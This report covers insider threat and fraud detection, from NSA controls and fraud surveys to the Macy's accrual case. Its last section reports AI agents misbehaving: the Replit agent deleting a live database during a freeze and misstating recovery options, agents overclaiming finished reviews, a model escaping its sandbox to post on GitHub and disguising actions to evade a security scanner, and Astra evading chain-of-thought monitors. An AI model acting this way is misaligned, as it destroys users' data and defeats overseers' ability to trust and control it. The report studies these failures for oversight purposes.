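The two attempts to reduce numbers failed partly because the NSA did not know how many people it had started with. It had listed its privileged users in a spreadsheet that it no longer had. After the leak it withdrew some people's access and made them reapply, then reported a reduction by comparing the new total with a starting figure it could not support. Officials also admitted writing some of the internal completion reports after they had declared the measures complete. The claim that 34 measures were complete was the NSA's own, and checks of the server rack doors began to show that it was wrong.

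The NSA replied that it had needed to move fast after the leak, and that no agency could eliminate the risk from insiders. The inspector general accepted that some of the risk had fallen, but thought a written plan with measurable goals would have achieved more. The House Intelligence Committee was harsher, concluding in 2016 that the NSA and the other intelligence agencies had not done enough to minimise the risk of another massive leak.

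None of this shows how well the two-person rule works when an agency fully applies it. The audit covered two-person access to rooms, which stops someone from plugging in a device alone. An administrator can still do a great deal from another building, so an agency also needs technology to oversee privileged users, one of the measures the NSA had not finished.

### How behaviour analytics works

A large agency's logs contain more entries than any security team could read, so many organisations use behaviour analytics. This software compares a person's activity with what is normal for that person and for colleagues in similar jobs.

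The software first turns the logs into daily counts for each person, such as documents opened or pages printed. From perhaps 30 days of these counts it calculates a baseline, which consists of the person's average, m, and the standard deviation, s, a measure of how much the count usually varies. It does the same for the person's peers. When a new count, x, arrives, the software scores how far it departs from the baseline:

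(x − m) / s

Suppose an analyst normally opens 40 documents a day, with a standard deviation of 10, and on Tuesday she opens 90. She scores (90 − 40)/10 = 5 against her own baseline. Her peers average 50 with a standard deviation of 20, so she scores only 2 against them. A simple system might average the two scores to get 3.5, then rank her against everyone else in the agency. If she ranks fifth and the security team has time to examine 20 people, someone will review her activity on Tuesday. She may have had a report due on Wednesday. The score shows only that the day was unusual, so a person has to find out why, preferably without relying entirely on her explanation.

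Misconduct that grows slowly can escape detection because the baseline rises with it. A colleague might also start at 40 documents a day but add one more every second day. His daily count would always be about eight documents above his 30-day average, so his score against his own past would stay below 1. After 200 working days he would be opening 140 documents a day and scoring 4.5 against his peers, but the average of his two scores would be only about 2.6, and he would rank below the analyst with the busy Tuesday.

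Misconduct that began before the software was installed is even harder to detect. If someone has taken 20 extra documents a day for years, the software includes them in his daily average of 60 and treats that as normal. Comparing him with his peers may not help, because 60 is well within their usual range. Keeping older baselines would expose more of the gradual changes, but would also cause more false alerts when people change jobs. Fixed rules avoid the problem, although someone has to decide in advance what to report. The Pentagon's software for reporting every write to removable media, for example, would treat the thousandth write the same as the first.

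### Tests on invented and real logs

Researchers seldom get logs from workplaces with known malicious insiders, so many test their methods on synthetic data from the CERT Division, a computer security group at Carnegie Mellon University. A program generates the logs of an imaginary organisation, and its designers include a few malicious employees.

*Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams* (Tuor, Kaplan and colleagues, 2017) used a version of the dataset with 4,000 employees and five planted cases. Its best model gave the malicious events an average anomaly score at about the 95.5th percentile. If each employee receives one score a day, about 180 will be above that level, so an agency that could examine only 20 people a day would miss a case with that score.

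Results on this data are weak evidence about real workplaces for other reasons too. The designers decided what normal work and betrayal look like, whereas real offices have reorganisations, shared accounts and staff who suddenly work all night for good reasons. Researchers who have used the same data for years also know what kinds of insider it contains. In one popular version, 70 of 1,000 employees are malicious, a far higher base rate than any employer would expect. In the screening example, most failed polygraphs were false alarms because the base rate was low.

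A more realistic test used the real computer activity of about 5,500 employees of a company, to which a separate team added invented misconduct. Senator, Goldberg and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, scored each employee's activity for each day. The 50 highest-scoring employee-days contained 65 times as many planted cases as 50 random ones would have. But if only one employee-day in 10,000 involved real misconduct, the same improvement would produce an average of about one real case in every three lists of 50. Investigators would have much less activity to check for each case they found, but most of the people flagged would be innocent.

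There is still little field evidence on how well these programmes detect insiders. The Ponemon Institute's *2025 Cost of Insider Risks Global Report* found that organisations took an average of 81 days to contain an insider incident, down from 86 in 2023. The difference is small, and a company that sells insider-risk software sponsored the survey. The survey also excludes incidents that nobody noticed. Government audits like the one at the NSA have mostly examined whether agencies installed their controls, rather than how many insiders the controls catch.

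### What Teixeira's colleagues noticed

Jack Teixeira maintained computer systems for an Air National Guard intelligence unit in Massachusetts, a job that required a top-secret clearance. From 2022 he posted classified information on Discord, a chat platform. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, after the material had spread to other sites and newspapers had reported on it.

People in Teixeira's unit had already noticed that he was looking for intelligence he did not need. According to a report by the Air Force's inspector general (U.S. Air Force, 2023), he asked very detailed questions at a briefing on 25 October 2022 and tried to answer others with what seemed to be top-secret information. When leaders asked about its classification, he told them it was classified but also available from open sources. They did not believe it was public. His superiors ordered him, for the second time, to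 stop his "deep dives" into intelligence, and wrote a memorandum. Although this was the third incident, he kept his access.

The inspector general found that nobody had given the proper security officials the full story. Some members of the unit knew about only one incident, while a few knew much more and deliberately held back details, partly because they feared that security officials would overreact. According to the inspector general, if any of three people in the leaker's supervisory chain had reported what they knew, officials would probably have restricted his access and shortened the leak by several months. Defense One (2023) reports that the Air Force disciplined 15 people and has since tightened its rules so that a clearance alone does not entitle someone to read everything on the network.

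By then, the national standards had required people to report colleagues for ten years. The supervisors issued orders and memoranda but kept the matter inside the unit. Having several witnesses helped less than one might expect, because people who work together tend to share the same loyalties and the same fears about what a report will do to a young colleague. If three people each had an independent 50% chance of reporting him, there would be only a one in eight chance that all three stayed silent, but shared loyalties and fears make that outcome more likely. They might report more readily if they knew that the first response would be a discreet look at the logs, and that nothing would go on the file of someone who turned out to be innocent.

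Publication or an outsider, rather than network monitoring, exposed Manning, Snowden and Teixeira. This is partly because leaks to the public are visible in a way that espionage is not. Agencies may also have stopped other leaks without announcing it. Still, Teixeira's large leak continued for more than a year, even though national standards had been in place for a decade.

### Privacy, morale and whistleblowers

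Critics object first to how much information these programmes collect. Under the 2012 standards, a central team can obtain an employee's payroll records, disciplinary file and polygraph reports as well as logs of computer use. The standards restrict this information to staff who need it, require agencies to consult lawyers and privacy officials, and make employees sign an acknowledgement that their activity may be monitored. These are real limits, but agency heads choose the officials who review whether the programme complies with them.

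Monitoring may also damage morale and so reduce the number of tips. Employees who feel treated as suspects have less reason to help their employer, and the fear of overreaction in Teixeira's unit suggests that this can affect detection directly. The usual reply is that visible monitoring deters people, as Hanssen said it would have deterred him. Both effects could be real, and we can't tell from his remark or the Teixeira report which is larger.

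The objection about whistleblowers is harder to answer. Techdirt's *NSA's Response To Snowden Leaks Isn't To Stop Spying* (2013) complained that the NSA had responded to the exposure of mass surveillance by making further leaks harder instead of collecting less. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised one of the programmes Snowden revealed, the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. A control that stopped Snowden would have kept that programme secret for longer.

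Defenders of the controls reply that the law gives employees other ways to report wrongdoing. The 2011 order bars insider threat programmes from deterring or detecting disclosures that whistleblower laws protect, such as a complaint to an inspector general. The House committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) argues that Snowden was not a whistleblower because those laws do not cover giving classified information to the public. But monitoring software cannot determine why someone is copying files. An employee who collects documents for a lawful complaint may trigger the same alert as a spy, and the alert goes to the agency that the complaint is about. An agency could reduce this risk by having its inspector general's office review such alerts before managers learn the employee's name, though employees who distrust that office would still have reason to stay silent.

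## How hidden frauds come to light: case surveys from 1996 to 2026

Colleagues often see signs of workplace fraud before an auditor does, and enough of them speak up that tips are the most common way fraud is discovered. The main evidence is ACFE's survey of fraud examiners, in which tips have ranked first in all 14 editions since 1996. Some colleagues say little, however, as in Jack Teixeira's unit, where several people noticed what he was doing and kept most of it to themselves.

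### How examiners say they found the fraud

For the 2026 edition, ACFE surveyed its certified examiners online from July to September 2025. It received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402. The median loss was $104,000 and the median duration was 12 months. A few very large cases raised the mean loss to about $1.46 million, even after ACFE capped the most extreme figures.

| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases | Median duration, months |
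|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 |
| Management review | 13% | 12 |
| Examination of documents | 5% | 12 |
| Reconciliation of accounts | 5% | 8 |
| Accident | 4% | 12 |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% | 7 |
| External audit | 2% | 18 |
| Surveillance or monitoring | 2% | 6 |
| Notification by the police | 2% | 24 |
| Confession | 1% | 14 |
| Other | 5% | not given |

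Tips exposed nearly three times as many frauds as internal audit. But the formal checks in the table (audits, reviews, document examination, reconciliation and monitoring) together found 45% of the frauds, slightly more than tips did. Some also caught frauds sooner. Frauds found through reconciliation had lasted eight months, against twelve for those exposed by a tip. The figures for the two kinds of monitoring are less reliable because each rests on a few dozen cases. Monitoring may also mostly catch frauds that are easy to spot early.

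Duration also varied with the type of scheme. Theft of cash on hand lasted a median of 9 months, presumably because somebody counts the cash regularly. Payroll fraud and tampering with payments lasted 13 months, false billing 14 and false expense claims 18. Expense fraud cost only about $1,900 a month, so a single claim may not have seemed worth questioning. Frauds in a company's published accounts lasted longest, at 24 months. The remaining types, including corruption and theft of goods, lasted 12 months.

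The typical workplace fraud probably costs much less than $104,000, because each examiner reported only their largest case and 29% of them had investigated more than 20 in two years. The respondents' jobs may also affect the ranking. Internal auditors made up 22% of respondents and would know most about the cases that internal auditors had found.

### Changes since 1996

In 1996, ordinary employees committed 58% of the reported frauds and managers 30%. In 2026, each group committed 41%, and the share committed by owners and executives rose from 12% to 16%. Corruption, such as bribery and undisclosed conflicts of interest, rose from 10% of cases to 45%.

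Part of this change comes from how the survey collected cases. The first edition required every certified examiner to submit a case, however old, and ACFE did not add cases from outside the United States to its main survey until 2010. Corruption is more common in cases from most other regions, but it still appears in 33% of the recent cases from the United States and Canada, so wider coverage does not explain the whole increase.

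The median duration of a fraud fell from 18 months in the 2016 edition to 12 in the 2022 edition and has stayed there. The median loss fell from $150,000 in 2016 to $117,000 in 2022, rose to $145,000 in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024), and then fell to its present level. ACFE associates the rise with the pandemic.

Victims have also become less willing to involve the police. They referred 69% of cases in the 2008 edition and 54% in the latest one. Among those that did not refer a case, 35% feared bad publicity. Studies of fraud based on court records would therefore miss a growing share of the cases that employers solve.

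### Who exposes the largest corporate frauds

ACFE's examiners mostly investigate people who steal from their employer. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, looked instead at companies accused of misleading their investors. They collected shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004 against American companies with more than $750 million in assets, removed those that looked frivolous, and kept 216 cases. For each case, they read about 800 news articles to find out whose actions first led to the exposure. By this test, the whistleblower at the energy company Enron was the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower.

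In about a third of the cases the company revealed the problem itself, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Among the other cases, employees exposed 17%, short-sellers 14.5%, and journalists and industry regulators 13% each. External auditors exposed 10.5% and the SEC 7%. Journalists' share rises to 24% if cases are weighted by the fines and settlements that followed. These figures may understate employees' role, because a case that began with an employee secretly tipping off a reporter would count as exposed by journalists.

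Dyck and colleagues explain the pattern mainly by how easily each group can learn of a fraud and what it gains by revealing one. An employee may come across the evidence during normal work, while a short-seller has to search published accounts for it. Auditors have good access but weak incentives to expose fraud. Half of the auditors who exposed one lost the client within about a year, compared with roughly 15% of those whose client's fraud came out some other way. As in Gujarat, the audited company chose its auditor. The auditors' share of detections rose from 6% to 24% after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when new standards gave them more responsibility for finding fraud.

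The same reasoning helps explain why tips expose so many thefts from employers. An auditor usually starts from the records, which the thief may have written. A supplier knows whether it delivered the goods, and a colleague may notice that a clerk's new car seems too expensive for her salary. In ACFE's survey, 39% of offenders were living beyond their apparent means. However, examiners recalled these signs after solving the case, and the survey has no matching figure for honest staff, so it doesn't show that an expensive car is strong evidence of theft.

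### What makes people report

Employees gave 55% of the tips in the 2026 survey, customers 21% and suppliers 11%. A reporting line that only staff know about would therefore miss many potential informants. Web forms carried 46% of the tips that came through formal channels, email 34% and telephone hotlines, once the most popular channel, 23%. These shares total more than 100% because some people used more than one channel.

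Many whistleblowers avoid formal channels and tell someone at work, most often their direct supervisor (32%). This can fail even when the supervisor is honest, as when Robert Hanssen's brother-in-law reported him in 1990. Managers committed 41% of the frauds in the survey, so an employee may also be reporting to the offender or the offender's friend. A second reporting channel outside the department deals with both problems.

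Fear of retaliation is a strong reason to stay silent. In the cases that Dyck and colleagues studied, 82% of the employees who gave their names said that their employer had dismissed them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. In 45% of all the employee cases, no individual was named. These employees decided that speaking up was worth the risk, and those who expected worse treatment presumably kept quiet. The average employee could therefore face worse retaliation for speaking up than the whistleblowers in the study did.

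A financial reward can outweigh an employee's fear of reporting fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who exposes a fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Such claims are more likely in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. In one study, employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries, and the difference remained after the researchers allowed for other characteristics of the industries. They found no sign that the legal protection Congress gave whistleblowers in 2002 brought more employees forward, although they had only about two years of data after the change. Employees may see protection as less certain than a share of the money.

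ACFE also recommends training staff to recognise and report fraud. It says that employees with training were more than twice as likely to submit a successful tip, because 71% of the employees who gave tips worked for organisations that provided training and 29% did not. But this overlooks the base rate, since 67% of all the organisations in the survey trained their employees. Per organisation, the difference is

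(71 / 67) / (29 / 33) ≈ 1.2

Training is therefore associated with about 20% more employee tips, which is still useful but far short of double.

### Organisations with and without each control

ACFE compares the frauds at organisations that had a given control with those at organisations that lacked it:

| Control | Organisations with it | Median loss with / without, $ thousand | Median duration with / without, months |
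|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | 71% | 84 / 186 | 10 / 18 |
| Proactive data monitoring | 49% | 70 / 150 | 9 / 16 |
| Code of conduct | 88% | 100 / 200 | 12 / 18 |
| Surprise audits | 44% | 74 / 149 | 8 / 16 |
| Required absence or job rotation | 27% | 65 / 128 | 8 / 12 |
| Formal fraud risk assessments | 51% | 80 / 150 | 10 / 15 |
| Fraud training for managers | 66% | 84 / 150 | 11 / 16 |
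| Fraud training for employees | 67% | 85 / 141 | 12 / 15 |
| Employee support programmes | 63% | 80 / 125 | 12 / 12 |
| External audit of accounts | 83% | 100 / 150 | 12 / 15 |
| Internal audit department | 80% | 100 / 150 | 12 / 18 |
| Hotline | 73% | 100 / 150 | 12 / 17 |
| External audit of financial controls | 72% | 100 / 150 | 12 / 16 |
| Management certification of accounts | 76% | 100 / 148 | 12 / 18 |
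| Anti-fraud policy | 65% | 90 / 126 | 12 / 15 |
| Independent audit committee | 69% | 100 / 125 | 12 / 15 |
| Dedicated fraud team | 54% | 100 / 125 | 11 / 15 |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | 14% | 100 / 108 | 8 / 12 |

All 18 controls are associated with smaller losses, which is a reason to be cautious about crediting any one of them. A code of conduct appears to halve the loss, as surprise audits do, but it is hard to see how a document could do that. The 12% of organisations without a code probably lack other controls too.

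Size can't explain most of the gap in losses between organisations with and without hotlines. Of organisations with at least 100 employees, 85% had a hotline, compared with 24% of smaller ones. But the median loss was $126,000 at organisations with fewer than 100 employees and between $100,000 and $123,000 at larger ones.

Industry may explain more, at least for duration. Banks and financial firms accounted for 439 of the cases, and their frauds lasted a median of eight months. Since 1996, American regulators have told banks to require staff absences, so the fast detection at organisations with this rule could partly reflect the other checks that banks have. Industry would not explain the smaller losses, because the median loss at financial firms was $100,000.

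A control can also improve these figures by exposing small frauds that would otherwise stay hidden. Suppose five firms with surprise audits each suffer one theft, of $10,000, $20,000, $60,000, $150,000 and $400,000, and five firms without them suffer the same thefts. The first group discovers every theft, and its median loss is $60,000. The second group never notices the two smallest, so its median is $150,000. The audits seem to have cut losses by 60%, although the thefts were identical.

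The survey can't show how much an organisation would gain by adding any one of these controls, but this doesn't mean the controls are useless. The randomised trials in Indonesia and Brazil are separate evidence that audits reduce theft.

### The hidden delivery costs at Macy's

Macy's, the American department store chain, had many of these controls when one employee hid about $151 million of delivery costs. The employee, who did the accounting for small-parcel deliveries, made false entries for nearly three years, from the last quarter of the 2021 financial year until the autumn of 2024. The company announced the problem on 25 November 2024 and postponed its quarterly results.

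The entries concerned accruals, a company's estimates of costs it has incurred but not yet paid. Understating them makes the company's costs and debts look smaller. According to Macy's, the employee also falsified supporting documents, acted alone and did not seek personal gain. The company found no effect on its cash or on payments to suppliers. The case might not count as occupational fraud under ACFE's definition, which requires personal enrichment.

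Internal control failed because Macy's relied on entries and documents from the same person. It later acknowledged a material weakness, or serious flaw, in its financial controls. If someone else had regularly checked the delivery companies' own statements of what they had charged against the recorded costs and debts, the growing difference should have shown up. Requiring that person to take leave at the end of a quarter might also have helped, if the stand-in had recalculated the accrual from scratch.

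The outside auditor, KPMG, approved three financial years of accounts that contained false entries. Checking that Macy's had paid genuine invoices would have revealed nothing, because the payments were real. Asking the delivery companies what they were owed would have been a better test. The false entries were also easy to overlook because they amounted to about 3.5% of the $4.36 billion in delivery costs that Macy's recorded over the period. An audit aims to find errors large enough to mislead investors, so an auditor can miss a smaller one without breaking any rule. Macy's has not explained exactly why the audits missed the false entries.

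Macy's staff found the problem while preparing the accounts for the quarter that ended on 2 November 2024. Suppliers often report fraud, but these had no reason to complain because the company was paying them.

### Estimating what nobody finds

The Macy's entries could have stayed hidden if staff had not questioned an accrual account that autumn. Dyck and colleagues used a short calculation based on Arthur Andersen's collapse to estimate that only about a third of large companies' misconduct comes to light in normal times.

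Let F be the share of companies that commit fraud and c the chance that somebody catches a fraud. Researchers can observe only the frauds that are both committed and caught, whose share of all companies is F × c. They can compare this share at companies with other auditors and at former Andersen clients:

(F_other × c_other) / (F_Andersen × c_Andersen)

The first assumption is that fraud was equally common in both groups before the collapse, so the two Fs cancel. The second is that the intense scrutiny afterwards exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients, so c_Andersen equals 1. The ratio then equals c_other, the chance of detection under ordinary scrutiny.

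The study followed 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies. It counted misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. One measure was restatements (corrections to published accounts), excluding clerical errors. The published results imply 51 restatements at former Andersen clients (14.4%) and 117 at the others (4.9%), so the others' rate was 0.34 times that of the former Andersen clients. For securities frauds exposed by auditors, the counts were 7 and 14, and the ratio was 0.29. Combining the two measures gives the estimate of 0.33. Most of its precision comes from the restatements, because seven fraud cases are very few, but a restatement does not prove intent to deceive.

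The estimate changes if an assumption is wrong. If the scrutiny exposed only 80% of the misconduct at Andersen's former clients, the normal detection rate would be 0.33 × 0.8, or about 26%. This is why the researchers call their estimate an upper limit. But if those clients had been 1.5 times as prone to misconduct as other companies, the rate would be about 50%.

To test the second possibility, Dyck and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny should have faded, and found no statistically significant difference between the groups. If Andersen's clients had been unusually dishonest, their misconduct would probably have kept coming to light more often than that of other companies. The result also suggests that the scrutiny exposed frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden. If it had only led to earlier discovery, fewer frauds should have come to light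 at former Andersen clients than at other companies in the later years.

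## AI agents' reports on their own work and the first monitoring of them: 2025 to mid-2026

An AI agent usually leaves a much fuller record than the employee at Macy's did, because the software that runs it can store every command it issues and every reply it receives. But Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that developers rarely follow each action, so they often rely on the agent's own report as their main account of what it did.

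### Five kinds of evidence

Suppose a travel agency asks an AI agent to cancel a customer's hotel booking and refund £300. The table lists the evidence the agent could leave, starting with what it controls most.

| Evidence | In this example | How far the agent controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Final message | A note that the booking is cancelled and the refund sent | Completely, because the agent writes it |
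| Chain of thought | Reasoning about which booking to cancel | Largely, though a hard task may force it to write out its steps |
| Transcript | The commands it sent and the replies it got | Partly; other software stores it, but some agents can tamper with it |
| Logs of the systems it used | The agency's database entry for the refund | Very little, unless it has administrator rights |
| Logs of outside parties | The hotel's and the bank's own records | Hardly at all |

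METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that agents tampered with some transcripts by faking tool calls during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, according to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026).

A record the agent can't alter may still lack what a checker needs. The hotel can confirm that somebody cancelled the booking, but it can't tell the agency whether the agent ignored an instruction to ask first. The chain of thought might show that, so it is worth reading even though the agent writes it.

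### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing an agent from Replit, whose platform builds software from plain-language requests. He had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had run commands without permission and had panicked when its queries came back empty. It also told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work, but he then recovered the data himself. The Stack, a technology news site, noted that Replit's documentation described rollbacks as covering database changes. SFist (2025) reported that Lemkin also accused the agent of fabricating reports and user data to cover up the deletion.

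The agent may have made its false statement about the rollback to mislead Lemkin, or because it lacked information about the recovery options. Its confession doesn't settle this. The agent used the word "panicked" afterwards, in answer to a question, and nobody had a separate record of why it deleted the data. Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts, although Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion.

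Masad announced better rollbacks, a planning-only mode for the agent, and automatic separation of development databases from live ones. Separation should help most, because it limits what an agent can delete whether or not its reports are true.

### Checking final messages against the record

Smyth and colleagues systematically tested the final messages of 12 AI models on five tasks, each of which involved reviewing a set of files small enough for the model to take in at once. One task was a security audit of billing software. The researchers compared each final message with the transcript and counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it had reached the model. Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The agent falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those incomplete runs, did not mention the gap in 27.5%, and disclosed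 it in only 19.6%.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. In a further experiment, agents that had to delegate parts of the review to helper agents opened more files, but most of their incomplete reviews were still misleading.

These rates may be unusually high. The researchers chose large, scattered collections of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, and they warn against applying the figures to all agent work. Yang and colleagues instead sampled reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or did not support.

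They also classified 339 claims that agents had retracted or corrected after a user objected, and 69% of these overstated success. In one case an agent reported that its change would ensure certain database tables existed. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent then found that its new routine discarded every command it was supposed to run. Because the agent had edited the code, a list of changed files would have appeared to support its report.

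*AgentSWE* (2026) checked some agents' claims against logs of their effects and the state of the systems they had used. In 13 of 33 runs that delivered a working result for testing, at least one claim contradicted this evidence.

Most of these false claims concern unfinished work, such as a file the agent said it had read but never opened, rather than unauthorised action. None of the studies had to establish that an agent intended to deceive. But if agents so often fail to mention gaps in a routine review, their final messages can't be relied on to disclose more serious misconduct.

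Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards the appearance of success, because the people or models that grade an agent's work can't always tell whether it did what it reported. They did not test this, but OpenAI had given a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3. OpenAI responded by adding impossible tasks to training and rewarding models for admitting failure. Its later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

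Software can do some of the checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector that checks whether the transcript supports each claim in a report. It scored 93% on a scale that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports, compared with about 80% for the same AI model when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The method depends on the transcript being genuine.

### What the chain of thought leaves out

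A chain of thought is text that the model produces, and it can omit what drove the answer, even though it appears to show the decision as it happens. Researchers often test for such omissions by planting a cue, such as a note in a multiple-choice question saying that a professor favours answer B. If the model chooses B when it would otherwise have chosen C, the note probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the note.

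In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in writing before answering, described the cue's influence in 59% of such cases, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training.

The kind of hint can matter even more. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, when solving logical puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This is discouraging for anyone looking for misconduct, because a leaked answer or a forbidden shortcut is also a kind of helpful hint.

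Omissions also occur without planted cues. A model may answer yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, then yes again when asked whether B is longer than A, with a different argument each time. At least one argument must be wrong, and the pattern suggests that something other than the stated reasons produced the answers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions and found that models trained to reason were more faithful than others, but not entirely so.

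An incomplete chain of thought can still expose misconduct. Researchers use "monitorability" to mean how well a reader can infer what a model did from its chain of thought. If a model has to work out the steps of a difficult theft in writing, a monitor can find those steps even if the model never states its motive. This protection weakens as models become able to do more without writing anything down.

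### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to improve models' self-reports directly. After the model answers, the system asks it for a confession, a second output in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. A separate judge scores the confession only for honesty, and the score does not affect the reward for the main answer.

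Suppose a model earns 10 points in training for an answer that cheats on a test. It keeps those points whatever it confesses, and an accurate confession earns it another 5. OpenAI researchers quoted by Willison (2026) compare this to an "anonymous tip line" on which the model can report itself and still keep its reward for the bad behaviour. Human fraudsters are not offered these terms, which may be why confessions exposed only 1% of the cases in ACFE's survey.

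OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model this way and gave it tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model had a 4.4% chance of breaking an instruction and then failing to confess. This seems to be a share of all test runs, so if the model misbehaved in half of them, it would have left 8.8% of its violations unconfessed.

In another experiment, OpenAI used a weak judge that the model could fool. The model learned to exploit the judge in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate. OpenAI argues that this happened because it is generally easier to give a truthful account backed by evidence than to invent one that will satisfy a judge.

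Nearly all of the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not recognised its mistake. An organisation therefore can't rely on confessions to reveal errors the model is unaware of. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and did not train the method on a large scale. The tests also can't show whether a model would confess in real use if it had a strong reason to hide something, so an organisation would still need other records to check the confessions against.

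### GPT-6 Astra gives monitors less to read

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable public model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the test results behind this statement. After Astra carried out a task, a second model, the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had changed its answer. The monitor generally did worse with Astra than with Sol when given only the chain of thought. It did better with Astra when given only actions and final outputs, though in one test this was because Astra hid a violation less skilfully. It again generally did worse with Astra when given everything,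 as OpenAI's production monitors are. The weaker results with Astra's chain of thought matter because monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those limited to actions.

Astra was harder to monitor mainly because it wrote shorter chains of thought, and sometimes almost none. It could also do much more than earlier models could without written reasoning. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

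OpenAI was still investigating why Astra had more control over its reasoning, but was "quite confident" that changes to the model's architecture were not the cause. Several outside researchers were nevertheless alarmed by one of those changes, a looped transformer design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly. Fortune (2026) reported that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

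OpenAI justified releasing Astra anyway by saying that it behaved better than Sol. The company re-created 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work and had both models continue them. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

Fewer flags could mean less misconduct or misconduct that is harder to see. Better behaviour probably explains most of this difference, since a monitor can see a deletion without reading the reasoning behind it. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, but excluding such tasks left the difference in flags about as large. The result is less reassuring about subtle misconduct such as deliberately poor safety research, which could look like honest mistakes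 to a monitor that can't read the chain of thought.

### How OpenAI monitored its own agents

By mid-2026 OpenAI employees were using a new model that could work unattended for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, explains why the company had to pause this use. Many safety controls for AI assistants check each action separately, blocking forbidden ones and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. The new model kept trying when a control stopped it, and could reach a forbidden result through steps that each looked acceptable.

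In one run, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model was working on a public benchmark whose participants were instructed to post on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and then posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen it and used the results.

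In another run the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to its problem. A security scanner blocked it, so it disguised what it was doing and tried again. It wrote, both in comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was getting round the scanner. The scanner could not understand these statements, though a person reading the transcript could have done so at once.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that examines its whole sequence of actions. If the monitor detects a possible attempt to bypass a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. This is better than asking the agent to explain its actions, as Société Générale's staff asked Kerviel to explain his. But the user wants the task finished and may be tempted to dismiss the alert, so a reviewer with no stake in the result would be a stronger check.

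OpenAI tested the new system by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misconduct than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. One missed case was a failed attempt to enter other employees' computing environments without a good reason, which some security teams might rate more seriously. OpenAI gave no catch rate, and replaying known failures can't show how well a monitor recognises new ones. The company restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since, although that claim depends partly on the monitor's ability to detect it.

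After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it had not monitored every training run or other use in which a model had tools. It had concentrated on internal use of its most advanced models and on their main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work.

In the replacement system, simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. The investigators examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the full sequence of events. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI aims to send this alert within 30 minutes of the suspicious activity surfacing. If the teams cannot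 establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour, which is how long the earlier model took to find its way out.

OpenAI required this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol used tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations. From 7 August, the monitoring also covered all use of Astra with tools inside the company, and in September OpenAI introduced a similar system for customers' use. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored.

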